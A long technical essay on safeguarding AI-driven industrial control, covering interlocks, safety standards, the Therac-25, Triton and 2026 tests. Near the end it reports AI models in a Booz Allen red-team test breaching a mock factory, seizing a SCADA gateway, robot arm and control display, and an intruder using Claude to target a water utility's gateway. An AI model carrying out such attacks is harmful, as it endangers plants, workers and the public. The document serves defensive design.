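| Equipment | Credentials | Code | Way in | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI host | Data team's accounts | Optimiser and operating system | Business or plant network | Plant data and predictions |
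| Gateway | Separate administrators and a key switch | Signed firmware or an FPGA | Command channel, local port | The value in each command |
| PLC | Control engineers' accounts | Control program | Engineering workstation, other conduits | First thermometer |
| Safety relay | None, only a locked panel | None | Physical access with tools | Thermal switches in the tank |

An intruder with the data team's password can send any setpoint, but the gateway passes nothing above 65 °C. To get a higher setpoint through, the intruder needs someone at the key switch or another route to the PLC. An intruder who takes over the PLC can open the control valve fully, but the tank still trips at 90 °C because the thermal switches respond to heat and accept no commands.

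But an attacker does not have to go through the layers in order. Someone who starts at the engineering workstation bypasses the gateway, which leaves the relay as the tank's only protective layer. A plant should therefore count its layers separately for each route an attacker could take. The relay is valuable because it still works on every route except the one through its own panel.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots, vehicles and other AI systems with physical bodies, and divides them into layers that also separate trust domains. It notes that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began, and recommends hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands during operation. The survey is not about process plants, but they have the same problem, because layers that look separate on a diagram can share something the diagram omits.

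In a common-cause failure, one fault or attack disables several layers at once. Ordinary cost-saving can make one possible. Suppose the plant connects the relay to the PLC's thermometer instead of buying a second one, and the thermometer sticks at 55 °C. The PLC adds steam to correct the apparent shortfall, and the relay doesn't trip when the real temperature passes 90 °C because the shared thermometer still reads 55 °C.

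Shared power matters less for a relay that trips when it loses current, but a surge on a common supply can damage the PLC and weld the relay's contacts together. Protection that needs power to act, such as an electric fire pump, fails along with the supply.

Protective layers are not independent if engineers program both the PLC and a programmable safety system from the same workstation, because malware on it can reach both. The Triton attackers reached a plant's safety controllers from an engineering workstation. A gateway and a PLC from the same supplier may also contain the same software library, with the same bug. Buying them from different suppliers helps only if both suppliers have not licensed that library from a third company.

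People can be a common cause too. A technician who calibrates both thermometers against the same faulty reference may leave both reading 10 °C low. The PLC then holds the tank at an actual temperature of 70 °C, and the relay doesn't trip until the tank reaches 100 °C. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) explains that the European machinery standard EN ISO 13849-1 covers measures against common-cause failure as well as component reliability.

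### The arithmetic of failure on demand

Engineers rate a protective layer by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when the plant needs it. Some relay failures reveal themselves immediately because they trip the tank. A weld may stay hidden until the next test or the next emergency. Call the rate of these hidden, dangerous failures λ and the time between tests T. Just after a successful test the relay almost certainly works, and just before the next one the chance that it has failed is about λT, provided λT is small. The average over the whole interval is half of that:

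PFDavg ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and technicians test the relay once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the result is 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 1 in 1,140. Testing every six months halves that figure. The formula assumes that the test finds every hidden failure and that the technician leaves the relay in working order.

The relay is only one part of the chain. Suppose the thermal switch has a λ of 8 × 10⁻⁷ and the steam valve has a λ of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. With a single channel, the three rates add up to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, and the chain's probability of failure is about 0.01. The relay contributes less than a tenth of this, so a better relay would hardly reduce it.

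The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, groups such figures into safety integrity levels. For systems that act rarely, level 3 covers 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ and level 2 covers 10⁻³ to 10⁻². The relay alone is within level 3, while the chain is at the border between levels 1 and 2. Rankin's article describes a relay-based system that has a level 3 certificate and more than 20 years of operation without a recorded failure, but it doesn't give the number of units. To show with 95% confidence that λ is below 2 × 10⁻⁷, a vendor would need about 15 million failure-free hours, or 86 units running for 20 years, and tests that would have found any hidden failures.

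If two layers each fail on 1% of demands, independently of each other, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ of demands. If 5% of each layer's failures instead have a cause that disables both layers, those shared causes alone make both fail on 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands. Independent failures coincide on another 0.0095², or 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times the rate for fully independent layers.

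| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Two layers at 0.01, nothing shared | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two layers at 0.01, 5% shared | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three layers at 0.01, 5% shared by all | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two layers at 0.005, 5% shared | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two layers at 0.01, 1% shared | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

A third layer with the same shared weakness adds almost no protection. Cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 1% helps more than making both layers twice as reliable. If technicians test two independent layers on the same day, the layers' chances of having failed peak at the same time of year, and the average probability that both have failed rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Testing them six months apart lowers it to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴.

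How often accidents happen also depends on how often the plant needs its protection. Suppose the tank would overheat once in ten years without its protection, and the protection fails on 1% of these demands. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. If an AI optimiser runs the tank closer to its limits and causes one such demand a year, an accident happens about once in 100 years, even though the relay hasn't changed. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, an unsigned page that cites IEC 61508, gives the rule that control failures should not place demands on the protective system more often than its designers anticipated. A gateway helps prevent accidents by keeping these demands rare.

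These figures describe random faults and don't apply to attackers, who can strike the day after a successful test. The calculation also assumes that emergencies and hidden failures coincide only by chance, but an attacker can disable the protection first and then overheat the tank. It leaves out design errors too, such as a threshold that an engineer has set at 190 °C instead of 90 °C, which will make the protection fail every time. To assess protection against attackers, a plant's engineers should check whether a given password, laptop or software update could disable each layer.

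### What the functional safety standards require

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to refineries, chemical works and similar plants. It allows normal control to count as a protective layer, and Marszal, in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, asks when it should count and how much credit it should get. The standard limits that credit when engineers have not built the control system to the standard's safety requirements. The plant may then count at most one further layer within the control system if that system caused the problem, or at most two if the problem began elsewhere. Each layer must be independent and separate from the original cause and from the other layer, to the extent that the claimed risk reduction requires.

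Under this rule, if assessors treat the optimiser, the gateway and the PLC as one control system, the plant can count either the gateway or a limit inside the PLC as protection against a bad setpoint from the optimiser, but not both. A safety relay with its own sensor and valve would count separately.

IEC also devotes a clause of the standard to preventing common-cause failures. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry body, lists reducing common-cause and systematic failures as its first reason for separating safety from control. It reports that products combining the two functions are increasingly common. These products rely on separate processors, dedicated input and output modules, and differences in hardware and software. These measures reduce the chance that one random fault will disable both functions, but they give less protection if the same engineering tool can reprogram both.

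IEC 61508 mostly leaves protection against attackers to other standards. The draft third edition of Part 1 addresses malevolent action only in its requirements for hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to IEC 62443 for the rest. The draft also clarifies how the scope covers AI. The second edition, published in 2010, is still current, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third as expected in early 2027. Part 2, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, reached the formal approval stage in May 2026, and the vote on Part 7 is due to close on 13 November.

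For AI, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. The report describes three ways to contain an AI component. A monitor can switch to a backup that uses no AI, such as another controller or power-off. A supervisory function can keep the AI component's output within limits. Or the system can take a vote among several AI models. The tank's relay is an example of power-off, and the gateway is an example of supervision.

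TR 5469 also describes two weaknesses of simple limits. If they are too tight, the AI component does little more than follow the limiter, and the plant gains nothing from the AI. And in a process with inertia, a limit on the command alone may not be enough. For example, a tank at 88 °C that is heating quickly will pass 90 °C even if the steam stops at once. TR 5469 suggests barrier functions, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a conventional controller can still keep the process safe. A gateway that used them would need the temperature and its rate of change as well as the requested setpoint, so it would also need trustworthy sensors.

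The document classifies AI by its relation to safety. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing the demand rate on a safety system. At level D, it has no effect on the safety function "due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control." A second scale classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully (class I), partly (class II) or not at all (class III). Deep-learning models are likely to be in class II or III. The difference between levels C and D matters greatly for plants because, according to the document, no adequate method is known for class III technology at level C. At level D, the existing standards apply whatever the technology, and the system may even keep learning while it runs.

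A company that uses a large language model as its plant optimiser therefore has a strong incentive to claim level D. The gateway supports this claim by segregating the optimiser and controlling its behaviour. But the optimiser can still choose setpoints within the permitted range that affect how often the tank approaches its trip point, which is almost exactly the report's example of level C. Level D seems defensible only if the hazard study shows that no permitted sequence of setpoints can raise the demand rate. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an easier case, in which the AI system informs operators about hydrogen leaks and is independent of the safety function. The researchers therefore conclude that it needs no safety backup.

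The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is in preparation. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements, including some for non-AI safety functions that keep a system using AI safe. BSI lists general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The comment period for Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still described the specification as under development in October. Feng and colleagues write that TR 5469 already formalises a convergence of safety and security. That seems too strong, because TR 5469 discusses hostile inputs to AI models, but a plant still has to use IEC 62443 to secure its gateway's passwords and network connections. Foster's view that industrial AI has no single comprehensive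 safety standard remains accurate.

### When a trip does harm

The main objection to adding relays is that each one can stop the plant when nothing is wrong. A false trip may ruin a batch and lose hours of production, and restarting can be riskier than steady running. Staff who have had several false trips may start to bypass the relay. An intruder can also cause real trips by pushing the process up to the threshold. Stopping some equipment, such as a hot reactor's cooling pump, is dangerous.

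Voting among sensors reduces false trips. Suppose each temperature sensor misses a real danger 1% of the time and gives a false alarm once in ten years. Suppose also that technicians repair a sensor within a day of its false alarm, and that the sensors fail independently.

| Sensors that must report danger | Chance of missing a real danger | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 100 | 10 years |
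| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |
| Both of two | 1 in 50 | 18,000 years |
| Any two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 6,000 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is a good compromise, and Rankin notes that plants can build it from wiring and trip amplifiers (devices that switch a contact at a set level), without software. Shared causes of failure worsen these figures too. If 5% of failures affect all three sensors, the chance of missing a danger rises to about 1 in 1,300, and a false trip comes about every 200 years. That is still far better than a single sensor. Voting cannot prevent trips caused when an optimiser has actually run the process too close to its limit. Preventing those trips requires tighter limits at the gateway.

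A staged response keeps the most expensive action for last. At the tank, an alarm could sound at 68 °C. At 72 °C, a relay could disconnect the AI system and the PLC could return the tank to 60 °C, which would often save the batch, since it spoils at 75 °C. The second steam valve would close only at 90 °C. A compromised PLC can suppress the alarm and the disconnection if both depend on it, so the valve must close at 90 °C even if neither has happened.

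Engineers also have to choose the safe state for each process, and sometimes for each phase of it. For the hot reactor, the relay should cut off the heat or the chemical feed but leave the cooling pump running. If cooling has to continue during a power failure, the relay can keep a valve below a raised water tank closed. When the relay loses its current, a spring opens the valve and water flows down to cool the reactor. The tank must hold enough water to last until the reactor has cooled.

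## Interlocks in software and in hardware: Therac-25 and laboratory machines

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine without much of the independent hardware protection that its earlier machines had. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits and regulators' files. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so much about how AECL developed the software remains unknown.

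### Two software faults and one missing interlock

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode, and the strong beam was safe only when the turntable was in the X-ray position.

AECL's older Therac-20 could run without its computer, which only added convenience. Independent circuits monitored the beam, and the machine also had mechanical interlocks. In the Therac-25, software took over most of these safety functions. Leveson and Turner note that this approach was becoming more common as companies decided that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense.

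On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She often made this mistake, because most of her patients received X-rays, and she corrected it within seconds. But one part of the program had already read the first entry and begun to set up the machine for X-rays. Setting the magnets that steer the beam took about eight seconds, and the program did not detect the correction she made in that time. Another part of the program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software never compared the beam settings with the turntable position, so the beam came on with X-ray settings and no X-ray target in its path.

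An interlock shut off the beam after about 0.3 seconds, but by then the patient may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180 rads. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the beam fired again. The patient died five months later. On 11 April, the same sequence of keystrokes led to an overdose for a second patient at the centre, who died within three weeks. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then practised the correction until they could type it fast enough to reproduce the fault. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them to type faster.

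The overdose at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987 had a different cause. During set-up, the program checked the turntable's position only if a one-byte variable was not zero. The program should have set this variable to a fixed nonzero number, but it added one each time the set-up routine ran. A byte can only hold values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

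The two faults were in different parts of the code, but both led to a strong beam with the turntable out of position. A single electrical contact could have prevented both. The contact would close only when the turntable was in the X-ray position, and the strong beam could not come on while the contact was open. Its designer would not have needed to know about either bug. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing individual bugs does not make a system safe, because almost any complex program can behave unexpectedly under some conditions.

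### How the older machine hid the fault

The Therac-20 also had the software fault behind the Tyler accidents. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class arrived, then not at all for months. After he heard about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen triggered the same bug that Leveson and Turner describe in the Therac-25. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

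The Therac-20's protective circuits worked so well that nobody had looked for the fault behind the blown fuses. AECL's engineers had reused Therac-20 routines for electron mode in the Therac-25, apparently without the quality assurance manager knowing. The Therac-20's safety record depended on both its software and its circuits, but AECL carried over only the software.

A plant could make the same mistake with a gateway. If an AI optimiser runs for two years without an accident, managers may conclude that it no longer needs strict limits, even though the gateway may have refused a dangerous command every month. They could check this in the log of refusals, but only if somebody investigates each refusal as a fault in the optimiser.

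In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, but it counted only failures of the computer's hardware, not programming errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. It modified the machines and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns that December, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim.

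In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL fit a potentiometer to measure the turntable's position independently. In November, Canadian regulators asked for additional hardware interlocks. Both requests came months before the deaths in Tyler. Extensive design changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors, came only with the 1987 recall.

### What "hardwired" means in physics laboratories

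Particle physics experiments have expensive equipment that many people operate over a network, and their designers generally assume that the control software will sometimes fail. *The ALICE TPC, a large 3-dimensional tracking device with fast readout* (Alme, Andres and colleagues, 2010) describes the interlocks on a gas-filled detector in ALICE, an experiment at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. The detector has a volume of about 90 cubic metres and an electrode at 100,000 volts.

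The detector's power supplies and some other devices have built-in trips. Electrical contacts also link subsystems, so one can shut down another without sending a network message. The supervisory software has interlocks too, which the designers use only against unwanted but harmless events. If the software crashes, the other two layers continue to protect the equipment.

These interlocks offer less protection if somebody misuses the software than if it crashes. The supervisory system sets the thresholds for the built-in trips. A crash leaves those thresholds in force, but an intruder could raise them and then overload the equipment. The links between subsystems also pass through programmable devices that can delay or disable them. Plants should therefore check whether any interlock still works when the software stops and whether the software can change it.

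Another ALICE detector has something close to a gateway's range limit. According to *The ALICE Transition Radiation Detector* (2017), its control system restricts settings such as high voltages to a nominal range so that an operator's mistake cannot damage the detector. If the cooling fails, a PLC cuts power to the electronics.

Physicists often call such systems "hardwired", even when software controls the trip. *Design and Implementation of Detector Control System for Muon Forward Tracker* (2020) uses the word for an ALICE safety system built from PLCs. Wires connect the cooling sensors to this system, which can switch off the detector's power even when the supervisory software has lost contact with the power supplies. The wiring removes the dependence on the network but does not protect against someone who can reprogram the PLCs.

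At Belle II, an experiment in Japan, the *Belle II Technical Design Report* (2010) called for a hard-wired interlock that would protect the silicon detector even if the control software malfunctioned. The team built the interlock with a programmable logic controller (PLC) for flexibility, according to *Design, Construction, Operation and Performance of the Belle II Silicon Vertex Detector* (2022). The control software has to keep resetting a counter in the PLC, and the interlock trips if the resets stop.

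The heartbeat works like the watchdog timer at the dosing plant, but it shuts the equipment down instead of falling back to a default. Shutting down a detector loses data, but a waterworks that shut down whenever its optimiser crashed would soon run short of water. A compromised program can keep resetting the counter while it sends harmful commands.

Another drawback of an interlock that is easy to change is that it is also easy to switch off. The *Muon (g-2) Technical Design Report* (2015), for an experiment on the magnetism of muons, describes a PLC interlock with channels that staff can bypass. It suggests adding a timeout that would automatically switch a bypassed channel back on. The interlock protects detector components, and other equipment handles life-threatening hazards.

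ATLAS, another CERN experiment, has a system that better fits the word "interlock". Its core is an FPGA, a chip configured as a circuit, and it receives temperature readings independently of the control software. *Production and Integration of the ATLAS Insertable B-Layer* (2018) calls the system "completely hardware based". That is a fair description of its decision logic, but someone with access to the programming port could change the limits, as with an FPGA in a gateway.

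Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years after the accidents, that where companies still use hardware backups, software often controls them. The same is true of the physics laboratories, although most of them describe the arrangement openly.

### Three systems of 2026

The same ambiguity appears in recent work on AI systems that control laboratory equipment. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write programs for an experiment that holds charged atoms in a vacuum and manipulates them with lasers. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write recipes for a sputtering machine, which knocks atoms off a solid target to build very thin layers. The FPGA interlock by Burtsev and colleagues,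 intended for a medical scanner, involves no AI but is a useful comparison because its check runs in a circuit.

| System | Where the check runs | Where the limits are | What would disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped-ion experiment | A program between the agent and the control server, with a simulation on another computer | The operator's configuration | Control of the program, a missing limit, or a route around the program |
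| Sputtering machine | The control application on a workstation | The application's interlock rules and access settings | Control of the application or the workstation |
| Scanner interlock | Logic circuits on an FPGA | The chip's configuration | A new configuration, false measurements, or a break in the output wire |

In the trapped-ion system, the agent submits a script to a filter. The filter searches the text for forbidden instructions, then runs the script in a simulation that lists every operation the real equipment would perform. It compares each operation with the operator's limits for that device, such as a cap on radio-frequency power. If every operation is within the limits, the filter issues a token that authorises that exact script once. Sensitive operations need a token from a person.

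"Hardware" in the paper's title refers to what the filter protects. Both the filter and the simulation are software. The paper describes no separate circuit that would hold the radio-frequency power below the cap if an intruder took over the filter. A physical limiter on the amplifier's output could enforce the cap in that case.

For software, the filter is unusually well tested. Wang and colleagues attacked it with 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of its internal interfaces. It blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including values that built up over repeated loops, and it approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set. But they designed it for an agent that makes mistakes and do not claim it would stop a determined attacker. Disguised code could get past the text search, and the simulation does not reproduce every feature of the equipment. One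 path also allows files written by the agent to run without review, which the researchers left open for efficiency and plan to close.

Checking a whole program in advance is also harder than checking one setpoint. The simulated light detector always reads zero, so the simulation never runs the parts of a script that execute only when light arrives. The filter is designed to reject such scripts but cannot recognise all of them. It also stores its approvals, so if an operator tightens a limit, a script approved under the old limit can still run until the operator clears the stored approval by hand. A gateway that compares each value with the current limit just before sending it avoids both problems.

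Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what happens when a script uses a device for which the operator has set no limits. They write in their description of the design that the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person, but their table of the filter's boundaries lists such channels as passing. Anyone copying the design would have to find out which is true, because forgetting a device is one of the most likely configuration errors. They took a simpler approach with the oven that supplies atoms to the trap and gave the agent no interface to it.

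The sputtering machine's protection, including its interlocks, is software inside its ordinary control application, which also receives the agent's commands. An access key determines whether the agent may only read data, may also run recipes, or may command devices directly. The application checks every command against the key and then applies its interlocks on what Penkov and colleagues call the "hardware thread", a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the rest of the program and handles the equipment.

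In this arrangement, commands from the agent and from the operators' screens take the same path, so the agent cannot avoid an interlock by using its own interface. But the program that relays the agent's commands runs on the same computer as the application, so an intruder who broke out of that program would already be on the machine that enforces the interlocks. The vacuum system is better separated, because a PLC runs it and the workstation can only read its state.

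Penkov and colleagues write that the safety layer "has not been tested against deliberate attempts to break it." They describe it from its documentation and source code, and do not claim that it would withstand an attack. The paper discloses that Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, and lists 16 defects found during the runs, several of them in that software. The evidence therefore shows that the layer works with a cooperative agent, a much weaker result than Wang and colleagues obtained for their filter.

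Some of the defects matter to anyone who connects an agent to a machine. A successful reply meant only that the application had accepted a command, and if an interlock then blocked it, this appeared only in a log. Power supply readings could be out of date, so in one run the agent did not detect that the supplies were delivering no voltage. Aborting a recipe took about 30 seconds, and a dialog box that needed an operator's response could stall the shutdown. An emergency stop that goes through this application has all of these weaknesses, which a relay in the power line avoids.

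Of the three systems, only the FPGA interlock enforces its limits in hardware. Its database and dashboard run on Linux, but the chip can trip the equipment even if both have crashed. For a plant, this independence matters more than the chip's speed. The chip reacts in about 3 microseconds when a measurement arrives over Ethernet, but a tank that warms by 2 °C a minute does not need such a fast response.

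A circuit can have weaknesses that a good relay avoids. Burtsev and colleagues' chip signals a trip by raising its output, the opposite of de-energise-to-trip, so a broken output wire could leave the equipment running. The paper describes no timeout for a sensor that stops sending data, so a heartbeat like Belle II's would be a useful addition. The chip also cannot monitor anything while it reloads its configuration. These problems look fixable. The design is still a prototype, which its builders tested on synthetic measurements, and the paper does not discuss tampering.

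### What hardware interlocks miss

An interlock responds only to the signals that reach it. In one run, the sputtering machine completed every step of a recipe on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the piece of glass and the machine had no sensor to detect that it was missing. Moving the interlocks from software into relays would not have prevented this unless someone had also thought of the problem and installed a sensor.

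Penkov also found that the machine's configuration swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. The emulator, a program that imitates the machine for testing, used the same configuration, so recipes that passed there would have released the wrong gas in the real chamber. He corrected the labels before the runs in the chamber. An engineer who wired a hardware limit according to those labels would have put it on the wrong valve, and that mistake would have been harder to correct than the labels.

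A plant with a gateway still has to test what it makes, because even correct limits do little to ensure that the product is right. The agent's first two mirrors came from a recipe that passed every check, but their repeating layers were about 20% too thick because carbon built up faster than the laboratory's records indicated. X-ray measurements of the finished mirrors revealed the error. After two corrections based on such measurements, the agent came within 0.79% of the target.

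Limits on single commands can also miss a combined effect. In the trapped-ion experiment, several channels can feed one laser beam. If two channels each have a limit of 50 milliwatts, the beam can carry 100 milliwatts without either channel exceeding its limit. Wang and colleagues leave the operator to set a limit on the total. A light sensor in the beam, wired to a shutter, would measure the total directly. Hardware protection tends to work best close to where the harm would occur, as with the thermal switches in the tank.

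The other objection to hardware interlocks is that they are harder to change than software. AECL sent US regulators its first plan for correcting the Therac-25 in June 1986 and the final revision in July 1987, and the second Yakima overdose happened in between. Hardware only partly explains the delay, because the regulators also wanted software changes and more testing. But a company can update the software on every machine it has sold far more easily than it can refit the hardware. Laboratories that change their experiments every week have an even stronger reason to keep most limits in software.

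This suggests putting only a few conditions in hardware, ones that will hold for the life of the machine. The rule that a strong beam needs its target in place would have stayed the same however often AECL rewrote the program. The best layer thickness for a mirror changes with every order, so it does not belong in a fixed circuit.

Engineers also have to know which conditions are dangerous. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation nobody considered, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in that coding errors contributed to the accidents. A relay designed from the same incomplete list of hazards as the software will miss the same hazards.

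## Attacks on protective layers: Triton and the tests of 2026

Unlike the Therac-25 accidents, the 2017 compromise of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia was deliberate. Attackers broke into the plant and put malware into its safety controllers, the programmable part of its safety instrumented system. The plant shut down automatically, and the investigation uncovered the malware, now called Triton. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre, describes it as the first attack to target such a system.

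### How the attackers reached the safety controllers

The attackers already had access to the plant's distributed control system (DCS) and could have shut the plant down from there, according to Tripwire. They targeted the safety controllers instead, and FireEye, the security company that investigated, believed they wanted to do as much damage as possible. An attacker who controls only the DCS can make a process dangerous, but the safety system should trip it in time unless the attacker also controls that system and prevents the trip. According to Israel Defense's *New Malware Caused Operational Disruption to Critical Infrastructure in Mideast*, FireEye had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were preparing to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident.

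The attackers gained remote access to the engineering workstation that staff used to program the safety controllers, according to the FireEye report that CircleID (2017) quotes. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) attributes the attack to a misconfigured firewall, malware alarms that staff overlooked, a key left in the wrong position and a previously unknown flaw in the equipment. Correcting any one of the first three might have stopped the attack.

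The key operated a four-position switch on the controller, a Triconex model from Schneider Electric. Staff had left the switch in the position that allowed programming. The attackers were apparently counting on this, which was reasonable because engineers have to turn the key for every legitimate change. Once the malware was in the controller, it gave the attackers full access whatever the position of the key, so turning the key back would only have made the controller look secure.

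This was possible because the attackers could change the code that ran on the controller. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on PLC security, describes how the previously unknown flaw let them add their own program to the controller's memory. The dosing gateway's key would have the same weakness if it only sent a signal to the software.

The plant tripped because the attackers made a mistake. According to *Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* (2021), they wrote data to memory in the wrong format, two of the safety system's three redundant controllers began to behave abnormally, and the system shut the process down. Engineers install redundant controllers to deal with random faults, and here the redundancy also caught an attacker's error. It would probably not have caught a correct program loaded into all three controllers, because their outputs would have matched.

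The Triton attackers set off the plant's safety system in June 2017, six months before the public learned of the malware. An unexplained trip can be the only visible sign of an intrusion, so it deserves the attention that the Therac-20's blown fuses should have received. FireEye later found the same group in a second critical infrastructure facility.

Before Triton, engineers generally believed that the safety system would prevent damage even if someone took over normal control. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) argues that the incident challenged this belief, particularly for plants where one engineering workstation serves both the control and safety systems. The 2021 paper on industrial devices recommends isolating the safety network, locking its programming terminals in cabinets, and connecting them only to that network. It also recommends an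 alert whenever a controller enters programming mode. An alert usefully supplements a physical key switch because nobody has to notice the key's position, but it must come from something other than the controller, which may be compromised.

### Firmware limits and the update path

Like the controllers at the Saudi plant, a gateway with limits in firmware runs a program, is connected to a network, and can be changed by someone with a key. It is also meant to prevent the damage an intruder wants to do, so a capable attacker has a reason to target it.

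An attacker who compromises the procedure for updating the dosing gateway could change its 120 mg/L limit. That procedure depends on the supplier that writes the firmware, the signing key, and the laptop or USB drive that carries a new version into the plant. In the SANS survey that Help Net Security reported, 24% of respondents named compromised removable media as a way into industrial networks, up from 15% a year earlier, and 30% named the supply chain, up from 21%. A signature gives no protection if the attacker alters the firmware before the supplier signs it. A flaw in the code that handles incoming messages could also let an intruder bypass the update procedure, as the attackers did with Triton.

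An intruder who raised the limit to 12,000 mg/L would have good reason to leave the rest of the gateway working. It would still pass and log requests for 104, and its status page could still show a limit of 120. Staff could test the limit every week by requesting 121 and checking that the gateway refuses. If it doesn't, the plant briefly doses at 121, well below the 160 at which the water becomes unsafe. This test would catch a careless intruder or a technician's mistake, but malware could be written to refuse 121 and accept requests above the limit only if they carry a hidden mark.

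A stronger check is to read the memory chip with separate equipment and compare its contents with a known good copy. Regularly restarting the gateway from memory that is physically write-protected unless someone turns the key also helps. A restart removes any code that an intruder placed only in working memory, but it doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in.

### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

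The Triton attackers had to learn in detail how one manufacturer's safety controller worked. Tests that the US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published on 6 October 2026 suggest that AI models can shorten such work. The company built a mock factory in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes a network with business, intermediate and production zones, containing PLCs, operator screens, a SCADA platform, a motor with its drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen used two advanced AI models from leading providers but did not name them.

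The testers gave the models the network's address ranges and some general direction, but no source code or engineering documents. The models needed human approval before exploiting any weakness or taking any action with a physical effect. Under these rules, the models met all eight objectives. One run took a little over 16 minutes from the first breach of the perimeter to actions in the control zone. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

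The tests did not measure what the models would do unsupervised, since a person could have stopped a bad step at each pause for approval. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* also points out that Booz Allen chose the environment and the objectives, and that nobody has replicated the results. Some support for the claim about speed comes from Anthropic, which describes work by the US national laboratory PNNL with its model Claude. PNNL estimated that Claude, using tools the researchers had prepared, reconstructed an attack on a model water-treatment plant in three hours instead of several weeks.

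The most important finding for gateway design concerns a SCADA gateway, which linked the supervisory software to the equipment below it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that this gateway held live, authenticated sessions with 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who took over the gateway could command all 14 without breaking into any of them. According to the model's output, it could also show operators false readings. It took over the control room's display. The tests did not show that false readings would deceive a real operator, although Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, did report normal operation while doing the damage.

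Attackers outside the laboratory also look for gateways. In January 2026, an intruder in a water utility's business network used Claude to survey it. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how Claude identified a server with an industrial gateway as a strategically significant target, although the intruder had given it no background on industrial systems. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls.

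In Booz Allen's laboratory, firewalls, network segmentation and security software slowed the models or blocked particular actions, and one controller at first refused a command to stop. In one run, a local-control setting kept a motor from starting remotely. Such a setting normally makes equipment take commands from its own panel and ignore the network. A remote intruder cannot change the setting if it is a physical switch, but may be able to if it is a parameter in the drive's software. One blocked run is weak evidence that either kind works, and the models often found another method when one failed.

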